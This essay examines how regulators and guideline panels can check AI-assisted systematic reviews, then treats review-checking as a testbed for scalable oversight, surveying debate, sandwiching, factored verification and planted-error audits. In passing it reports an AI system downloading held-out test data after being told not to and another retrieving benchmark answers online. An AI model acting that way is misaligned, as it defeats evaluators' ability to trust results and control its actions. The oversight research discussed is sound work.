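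The regulator's report is probably the most efficient of these checks. It lists trials that the company had to disclose for another purpose, so the company risks discovery if it leaves an unfavorable one out of the review. The report helps much less with trials of competing drugs. If the company compares its drug with a rival using separate placebo-controlled trials of each, it gains by omitting the rival's best results, and the report on its own drug would not include those.

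Language models give a company with a stake in the result a new opportunity to repeat a review and choose the version it prefers. In the review of how gaze conveys meaning, two runs of the same model had almost the same recall but classified 94 records differently. A company could run its screening ten times and submit the run with the most favourable pooled estimate. If the estimates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the log odds ratio, the most favourable of ten would be about 0.08 better than the average, and every decision in the submitted record would still be genuine. Having ten human teams repeat the review would take far longer and involve many more people who might object.

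An agency can make this harder by asking the company to register the model, the prompt and the number of runs beforehand, and to submit the results of every run. The agency should also draw the audit sample itself, after the company has submitted its complete list of exclusions, because a company that draws its own sample can discard an embarrassing one and draw again.

None of this addresses what may be the more common weakness in company dossiers, which is that the submitted studies cannot answer the question. IQWiG published its 1,000th dossier assessment in September 2026, after 15 years of the current system. In *15 Jahre AMNOG zeigen* (2026), it complains that manufacturers still often submit such studies, for instance by comparing a new drug only with placebo when standard treatments have existed for years. Even if a machine extracted the data from those trials perfectly, the agency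 would still not know whether the drug was better than what patients already take.

### What agencies ask of companies that use AI

A survey funded by the drug company Roche searched the guidance of all 53 members of the international network of health technology assessment agencies. By October 2025, only three had published official guidance on using AI to produce evidence: IQWiG, England's NICE and Canada's Drug Agency.

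The same survey found 111 published health reviews that reported using AI, nearly all since 2020. They used it 134 times, including 88 times for title and abstract screening and 21 times for data extraction. None used a fully autonomous system. The survey rated 51 of the reviews at high risk of bias, 51 at low risk and nine as unclear. Under the rating tool, several stages should have at least two human reviewers, so some reviews may have scored badly because AI replaced a person, regardless of how accurate it was. Only two of the articles had authors from drug companies, and the survey did not cover companies' submissions to agencies, which are mostly a separate body of work.

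NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* sets the most detailed conditions. They apply to manufacturers and to the outside groups that assess manufacturers' evidence. Submitters must declare and justify any use of AI, validate the method and report the human input, and they remain accountable for everything in the submission. NICE wants AI to bring "augmentation, not replacement, of human involvement", but does not specify how much of the output a person must read. A company that audits 400 of 10,000 exclusions could therefore claim to comply, and an assessor could reasonably disagree.

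NICE also says that submitters should present more explainable and common methods first if these may be robust, and use less transparent ones as a supplement. Taken literally, this would require a company to have people screen everything before showing NICE the machine's version, which would remove most of the saving. NICE may not intend this to apply to screening. NICE's *How this position statement was developed* lists screening among the possible uses of AI and describes data extraction as less well established, but adds that listing a use does not mean accepting it.

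NICE sets its strictest conditions for AI methods that estimate how one treatment compares with another. It calls these methods higher-risk and asks for sensitivity analysis, comparison with other methods and a discussion of how the results fit the other clinical evidence. An assessor would be right to ask for the same analyses when a model decides which trials are pooled, because that decision can change the comparison just as much. This holds even if the company argues that the conditions don't apply because ordinary software did the pooling, as it usually does in a machine-assisted review.

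The *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from Canada's Drug Agency adopts all of NICE's positions with small changes. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the agency added guidance in July 2026 on using AI to extract data from patients' records. Mondaq's *AI-Generated RWE*, a legal summary, says that companies should report how well human annotators agreed, how the test data differed from the data in the submission, and how errors could affect the analysis. The guidance does not cover published trials, but the reader of a systematic review would learn more from those three items than from a general assurance that a human was involved.

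For its own work, IQWiG's standard is that two people select studies independently at every step. For faster work, including dossier assessments, it allows one person to select studies and a second to check the result. According to the Roche survey, it also accepts validated software as an aid in screening titles and abstracts.

European countries have assessed cancer drugs and certain novel therapies jointly since January 2025, and IQWiG notes that each country can use the results in its own decisions. Four joint assessments had appeared by September 2026, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelbewertung* (2026) reports that the German committee that decides on drug benefits has taken one into account for the first time. Omitting a trial from a joint assessment could mislead many countries at once, which would justify a much more thorough check than any one country would pay for. The older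 European guideline that the Roche survey examined mentions screening software but makes no specific recommendations about AI.

These policies are likely to change soon. NICE last reviewed its position in August 2024 (NICE, 2024) and intends to replace it with best-practice guidance. In *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE promises a framework for AI in evidence generation, synthesis and review by March 2027. The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline producers, has set up a working group to write its own guidance, and NICE also points companies to that group.

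NICE's longer-term ideas go well beyond its current position. In a February presentation, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, Sonabend-Friend (2026) described a possible future with AI agents "trusted to perform without human intervention", such as by carrying out an entire systematic review. This is a topic for research, not a policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule against replacing people.

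In their statements, the agencies do not name any submission they accepted, questioned or rejected because of AI. NICE writes only that it believes companies are already using AI for several purposes, though one might expect it to know, since it asks companies to declare such use. Either few companies have used AI in ways they consider worth declaring, or some have not declared it.

### A cheap tablet with 80 trials

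How much checking an outsider should demand can vary widely with the decision, as two invented examples show. In the first, a guideline panel considers the daily migraine tablet. The drug is old and cheap, doctors know its mild side effects well, and patients can stop taking it at any time. The panel would make a conditional recommendation if the tablet prevented at least half a migraine day a month. The review found 1.4 fewer migraine days a month (95% interval 1.0 to 1.8) across 80 trials with similar results, and random spot checks of 400 exclusions and eight trials found no errors.

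The clean sample of 400 leaves room for up to 73 missed trials. Suppose all 73 exist, are as large as the average included trial and found no benefit at all. The pooled benefit would then be

(80 × 1.4 + 73 × 0) / 153 = 0.73 days

This is still above the panel's threshold. Even starting from the lower end of the interval, 1.0 day, the result is 0.52 days. Bringing the estimate of 1.4 days down to half a day would take 144 such trials, which leaves a wide margin for trials the search missed.

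Even after the extraction check, up to 23 of the other trials could contain errors. If the model had reversed the sign of the effect in all 23, and the trials had equal weight, the true benefit would be about 0.6 days. Both worst cases together would reduce it to 0.3 days, below the threshold, but that would require two very unlucky samples and errors that all favoured the drug.

The panel should also ask someone to compare the standard deviations of all 80 trials, in case a standard error mislabelled as a standard deviation makes one trial dominate the average. After that, the panel has good reason to go ahead, even though the same audit would be far too weak to show that the review is complete.

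### An expensive drug with three trials

In the second example, a company asks a health service to pay for a new drug. Its model excluded 2,000 records and kept three trials of equal size, which together had 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on placebo. The drug costs £2,500 more per patient than current care. Each trial implies a gain of 0.10 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines how long people live with how well. The drug therefore costs £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained, and the agency will pay up to £28,000.

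If the model entered one trial's effect at twice its true size, the true average gain is 0.083 years and the cost is £30,000. If the model instead missed a fourth trial of the same size that found no gain, the cost is about £33,000. Either mistake would change the decision.

A random sample is of little use here. If the agency read 400 of the 2,000 exclusions, it would still miss a single wrongly excluded trial 80% of the time. One person could read all 2,000 in about 17 hours at half a minute each, which is little time for a decision that may commit a health service to years of spending. The agency should also run its own search, including trial registries, because the missing trial may not be among the 2,000 records.

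The drug may also cause serious liver damage, which the review records in six patients on the drug and two on placebo. That is an excess of 2.7 cases per 1,000. The agency would restrict the drug if the excess were above 3, and one overlooked case on the drug would raise it to 3.3. Two people should therefore trace every count back to the fullest report of each trial. For its own assessments, IQWiG prefers the manufacturer's clinical study reports to journal articles, because only the study reports contain nearly all the information from a trial.

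Even perfectly verified data would not settle the question of liver damage, because the studies included too few patients. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the excess runs from about one fewer to six more per 1,000. The agency could pay for the drug only while the company collects more safety data, or it could refuse to pay.

| | Cheap tablet, 80 trials | Expensive drug, three trials |
|---|---|---|
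| Disclosure | Which records and numbers people checked, and how they chose them | The same, plus the model, the prompt and the results of every run |
| Search | Compare the included studies with trials the panel's experts know | Run a separate search and consult registries and the regulator's report |
| Excluded records | A random 400 of 10,000 | All 2,000 |
| Extracted numbers | All numbers from eight random trials, and a comparison of standard deviations across all 80 | Every number, traced by two people |
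| Sensitivity analysis | Add 73 trials that found no benefit | Halve each trial's effect in turn, add a trial with no gain, add one case of liver damage |
| Rare harm | Safety records from long use | Every count, including zeros |

The second review needs much more checking per trial, but it contains so few trials that the whole job is manageable. An agency that set one standard for both reviews, such as checking 10% of everything, would waste effort on the tablet and learn almost nothing about the drug.

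### A doctor with five minutes

A doctor in a clinic can do none of this, and may never see the review. Suppose a patient with migraine and liver disease asks about the tablet. The doctor types the question into an AI answer service and gets an answer that cites the review. It states that the tablet prevents 1.4 migraine days a month and that most people tolerate it well. The doctor is relying on the trials, the machine that selected them and extracted their data, and a second machine that summarised the result.

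The summary may be the weakest of these, because Wu and colleagues found that even GPT-4o with web search often made statements that its sources did not support. Current services may well do better, but opening the source is the most worthwhile check and takes less than a minute. The doctor should look there for the number, the comparison and the kind of patient. The review might show that nearly all the trials excluded people with liver disease. The figure of 1.4 days would then be correct but of little use for this patient, and the drug's official safety information would be a better source.

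Asking a second AI service is quicker but may add little. If both services took their answer from the same review, their agreement shows only that both read it correctly. The same is true of a guideline and a journal commentary that rely on that review, although the doctor might count the review, guideline and commentary as three sources.

A guideline from an organisation that has checked the review is a better shortcut. The doctor can also spend the remaining minutes on decisions that are hard to reverse. If the patient had a healthy liver and the doctor wrongly believed that the cheap tablet worked, the patient would spend a few months on an ineffective treatment, and their headache diary would probably reveal the mistake. If the doctor wrongly believed that a drug does not damage the liver, nothing similar would reveal the mistake before someone was harmed.

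A label saying "produced with AI" would not help the doctor much, because it would apply both to a review in which a model was an extra reader alongside two people and to one in which nobody read the excluded records. Knowing that advice comes from a machine also doesn't reliably make people careful. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment believed the suggestions came from an AI product, and many followed the wrong ones. The experiment didn't test the same suggestions without the AI label, so it can't show whether the label made the radiologists more or less trusting.

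The panel could use the same space more usefully by telling the doctor how much the unread part of the review matters. For the tablet, it might write, "This advice would stand even if the review had missed 70 trials that found no benefit." A doctor can understand that in a few seconds.

### Should human-made reviews face the same demands?

One objection is that hardly anyone asks this much of reviews made by people. Most of the published meta-analyses of harms that Xu and colleagues checked contained data they could not reproduce, and panels and agencies have relied on reviews like these for decades. If only machine-assisted reviews have to meet this standard, decision-makers may choose a worse review because people did all the work.

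As in the argument over otto-SR, defenders of a stricter standard for machines can reply that a second person already checks much of a conventional review, and that a model can repeat one mistake across many reviews. They can add that a company can easily rerun a model until it gets a result it likes. These are good reasons to ask some extra questions about AI, particularly about the number of runs and the model's version, but they do not justify accepting an unchecked liver count just because a person typed it.

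It makes more sense to base most of the checking requirements on the decision the review will inform. The agency considering the expensive drug should trace all the numbers from its three trials, whether a person or a machine extracted them. The panel considering the cheap tablet can accept a light check of either kind of review. IQWiG already comes close to this with company dossiers, because its staff evaluate the search and study selection in every one.

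A common standard would also encourage companies to be honest about using AI. At present, a company that declares its use of AI invites questions it could avoid by staying silent, and an agency cannot easily tell from a table of results who or what filled it in. If the agency checked the key numbers either way, the company would have much less to gain by hiding how it got them.

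## Systematic reviewing as a test of oversight for AI research assistants

An agency that has to judge a review it cannot fully read faces a small version of the problem of scalable oversight in AI safety, which is how people can supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues about making good use of limited human oversight. Much later work has focused on difficult tasks, which AI systems may do better than their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to such large volumes.

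Research on checking machine-assisted reviews arguably fills part of that gap. The migraine review's 10,000 exclusions are mostly easy to judge one at a time, and hard to check only because there are so many. The argument for using systematic reviews to test oversight runs as follows:

1. Systematic reviewing is real research work.
2. It divides into decisions that the reviewers can record.
3. People can later establish whether many of those decisions were right.
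4. Errors have consequences that people can measure.
5. Therefore researchers can compare methods of oversight by trying them on systematic reviews.

*A question of trust* (O'Connor, Tsafnat and colleagues, 2019) is about why reviewers distrusted automation, but it also supports the second and third premises. It notes that screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment are all classification tasks, so evaluators can score a tool on them much as they would score a diagnostic test. Many oversight experiments instead use quiz questions, where a wrong answer affects only the score.

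### Supervising steps and splitting questions

Process supervision means checking the steps of a piece of work rather than only its result. People can't compare the migraine review's estimate of 1.4 fewer days with the truth, but they can check whether each exclusion and standard deviation is right. They may also find two errors that cancel out, which a check of the result alone would miss.

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for supervising individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming. This supervision works well when someone can verify the answer at each step, but open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers. A systematic review contains both kinds of step. A person can verify an extracted number, but two experts may never agree on a risk-of-bias rating.

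Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, studied the related idea of splitting a hard question into small, manageable ones. Elicit, the research assistant used by some of the review teams described earlier, began as an Ought project and became a separate company in 2023. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) applied the idea to research summaries. The method splits a summary into claims, asks a language model how likely it is that the source supports each claim, and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole summary.

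On 4,000 test items, ChatGPT detected subtly false summaries with 71.2% accuracy using this method, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt. Splitting the question barely helped GPT-4, the stronger model, which scored 76.2% with this method and 75.5% when it reasoned about the summary as a whole.

George and Stuhlmüller then had models answer 200 research questions, each from eight abstracts. The method flagged an average of 1.26 unsupported claims per GPT-4 summary, and 0.69 after GPT-4 used the criticisms to revise the summaries. When they inspected about a hundred verdicts, they agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore estimated that the true number fell from 0.84 to 0.46. The same method scored the summaries before and after revision, so some of that fall may come from rewording that passed the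 check without correcting the claim.

Even small questions were sometimes hard. When Elicit gave academic claims to contractors without specialist knowledge, the contractors agreed with each other on only 38% of the unsupported ones. The method also provides nothing to check when a summary omits a trial.

### Non-experts who supervise a stronger model

Researchers can test oversight before any model surpasses the best experts, by using supervisors who know less than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes this design, which is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert supervises the model with the help of an oversight method, and the expert, who can judge the work reliably, then assesses how far the non-expert fell short.

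In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. They answered 55% correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone was right on 75%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

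In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the people had probably helped by knowing things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

Debate is a more elaborate method, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The 68 participants were right in 70.1% of 448 debates and 60.0% of 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. The gain over the adviser was clear for people with mainstream views about COVID-19 but not statistically significant for sceptics.

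However, the experimenters told the adviser which side to argue, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. By the counts Rahman and colleagues published, people with an adviser were right 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people had trusted it as much, an adviser that argued for the right answer more than about 70% of the time would have led them to be right more often than debate did. Since otto-SR extracted 93% of its data correctly, this experiment gives little reason to replace a single good extractor with two that argue against each other.

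*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions chosen so that neither people nor models would already know the answers. Weaker AI models in the same role did not correct themselves, which is a reason to be careful about replacing the human judge with a weaker model. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, but it gives a P value of 1.0 for this, which provides no statistical support.

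### Research reports with planted errors

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how well people check AI research. The system it describes, also called DiscoveryAgent, uses AI agents to analyse scientific data and saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers generated a paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations from one of the system's runs and planted 36 errors in it. Eight people then had an hour each to find them. Four had only the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also had an AI auditor that could search the complete record.

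The people with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors, and the others found 0.25. The difference is large even with so few people, but the first group had both an AI assistant and a better record, so we can't tell which of them helped. Even the group with the auditor found only about a tenth of the errors. Queen and colleagues also counted all planted errors equally, whereas someone checking a review should care mostly about the ones that change its conclusion.

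Their second test used the auditor without people. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, changed 25 to exaggerate the results, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the altered ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it could search DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 when it had only the report. A program that flagged every claim would have scored 0.667, so the model seems to have missed most of the alterations without the record.

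These figures measure whether a report matches its record, not whether the record is right. A real review would also contain far fewer errors than this test. An auditor that missed 3.5% of errors and wrongly flagged 3.5% of correct claims would have an F1 of 0.965 here. In a review where 2% of the numbers were wrong, only about a third of its flags would be right, so a person would still have to look up every flagged number.

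False alarms therefore need counting too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives AI reviewers 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies in each of two fields. The clean copies help with counting false alarms, but real papers may contain mistakes that nobody planted, so someone has to judge whether each complaint about a clean copy is justified.

*Tampered ML* (2026) plants a single flaw in the design of a machine-learning study and asks models to compare the altered version with the original. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and their answers changed with the order of the two versions. The paper describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because real research may have several interacting flaws and comes with no clean version for comparison.

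### When a model has already seen the review

Old reviews are convenient for testing a model because experts have already worked out the answers, but the model's training data may include the published list of eligible studies, the extracted numbers and the conclusion. Suppose a model would keep 80% of eligible studies it had never encountered, but has memorized half of the eligible studies in a published review and always keeps those. Its measured recall on that review would be 90%, but on a new question it would miss 20% of eligible studies, twice the share that the test suggests.

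Contamination of this kind could also make the wrong checking method look best. If a researcher changes a standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4, an AI auditor that has memorized the published table can flag the error without opening the trial report. The auditor would seem far better than a person who had to look up the number, but it would not have this advantage on a new review.

It isn't clear how much models have memorised. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of three older models, which recalled at most 13.7% of the references in 11 published reviews. Newer models may recall more, and recognising a study in a list is easier than naming it from memory. O'Connor and colleagues wanted public datasets so that developers could test their tools on the same material. That was a good idea in 2019, but public datasets may now end up in the next model's training data.

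Models can also look up the answers during a test. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos, a competing system, from their protein comparison because it had retrieved the answers from the internet. An early run of their own system downloaded the held-out test data after they had told it not to. An experiment on checking therefore needs trials published after the models' training cutoff, and models without web access.

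### An experiment that compares checking methods

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using debate or other scalable oversight methods in production. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that earlier experiments, especially those on debate, do not generalise to other methods, and they call for a common test. Cochrane's CESAR study compares tools for producing reviews, and a similar experiment could keep the tool the same and compare ways of checking its output.

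Researchers would first choose ten clinical questions for which every included trial first reported results after every model's training cutoff. Preprints and conference abstracts count as first results, so checking the journal publication date is not enough. Few questions will have 80 trials that recent, and most of these reviews would probably include between five and ten trials. Experts would do each review by hand, compare their data with trial registries, and keep everything private until the experiment ended, though these reference reviews would still contain some mistakes.

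A model would then do the same reviews, each with three outcomes. For each outcome, the researchers would plant one material error and one that made almost no difference. They would already have confirmed that the first was material by rerunning the analysis and comparing the result with a preset threshold. The planted errors would include wrongly excluded trials and missing results as well as wrong numbers. The researchers would leave the model's own mistakes in and score them separately.

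Each checker would have six hours per review and would use one of five methods.

| Method | What the person does for six hours |
|---|---|
| Random sample | Reads randomly chosen exclusions and traces randomly chosen numbers |
| Disagreements | Settles the items on which two models differ |
| Influence | Traces the numbers that would change the conclusion if they were wrong |
| AI auditor | Questions a model that can search the whole record |
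| Own judgement | Checks whatever seems most likely to be wrong |

The main outcome would be the share of material errors that checkers found and corrected. The researchers would also count the correct entries that checkers changed to incorrect ones, and include some reviews without planted errors.

Two comparisons would need no human checkers. In one, the researchers would accept everything the model produced, because participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues did worse than this would have done. In the other, the AI auditor would correct whatever it flagged without human help. If people with the auditor did no better than the auditor alone, their six hours would have added nothing.

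The influence method has an unfair advantage at finding wrong numbers, because it identifies important entries with the same calculation that the researchers use to define a material error, but not at finding wrongly excluded trials, which have no numbers in the analysis to rank. The researchers should therefore report results separately for each kind of error. They should also report how much computing was used, since equal human time may hide a very large difference in how much the AI auditor uses.

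If one method caught half of the material errors and another caught 70%, researchers would need about 93 material errors per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three errors in one review are not independent, because a careful checker may catch all of them. With a correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need about 130 errors, or 44 checks, per method. If 44 people each used all five methods, on five different reviews, the checking would take 1,320 hours. That is not much more than the 1,100 hours that Lin and Yeh estimate for one traditional review, although the expert reviews would add a lot to the cost.

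The results would also go out of date. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 work on four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. A ranking of methods for today's models might not hold for later ones, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new trials.

### How well the premises hold

Systematic reviewing is research, but it is unusually orderly because the protocol sets the question and the criteria before the model starts.

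Reviews divide into decisions, but a system may not record those decisions accurately. In Cruz and colleagues' PARIS, the agents communicate only through saved files, and the system checks that each file exists and has the right form before moving on. Even so, the developers' audits found study counts that changed as work passed from one agent to the next. Queen and colleagues found that auditors can also miss errors because of how a record is organised. When they had AI auditors search Kosmos's record, three of six failed to notice that a report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%, because the summary only pointed to another file that held the true figure.

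People can later check most extracted numbers and exclusions, but often not risk-of-bias ratings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the same point about AI safety research. Oversight methods that split up a task assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts however small they are. Splitting is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. The paper adds that people who combine judgements as if they were independent will be too confident in the overall result. In a systematic review, 80 ratings may all look reasonable but share one mistaken assumption about what counts as adequate randomisation.

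The consequences of an error are easiest to measure when a review ends in a pooled estimate and someone has set a threshold for action. Many reviews only describe their findings in words, so a person must also judge whether an error was material.

The conclusion therefore holds for work with fixed criteria and checkable steps, which includes much of what AI research assistants do. Results for accidental errors may not carry over to a system that produces errors where checks are weak, because a method that catches most accidental errors may catch few of these.

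### Research without fixed criteria

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines work that lacks fixed criteria. It uses papers that two research teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. Members of the original teams then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

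The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. But the agents' research judgement was poor. They tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the ideas when the first results were weak, and wrote papers about the failure. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

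Someone who traced every number in these papers back to its source would probably have found few errors. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. The serious faults were in the choice of data, the size of the tests and the conclusions the agents drew from them. Unlike a systematic review, this research had no protocol that settled those matters in advance.

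The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A human supervisor could have helped a great deal by telling the agents which objection mattered most. Counting the planted errors that a supervisor catches would not measure the ability to identify the most important objection.

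This kind of test is also much harder to score than a systematic review. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. There were also only two papers, although a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. Independent reviewers would not solve the problem. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been judged again.

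For work like this, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the supervisors with comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, development that depends on the research stops until they can. A lead author who had scrolled through only one page of the migraine review's exclusions would fail such an audit, even if every exclusion were correct. But passing would not show that the research was sound, because a team could explain its experiment perfectly without realising that the dataset was too small.
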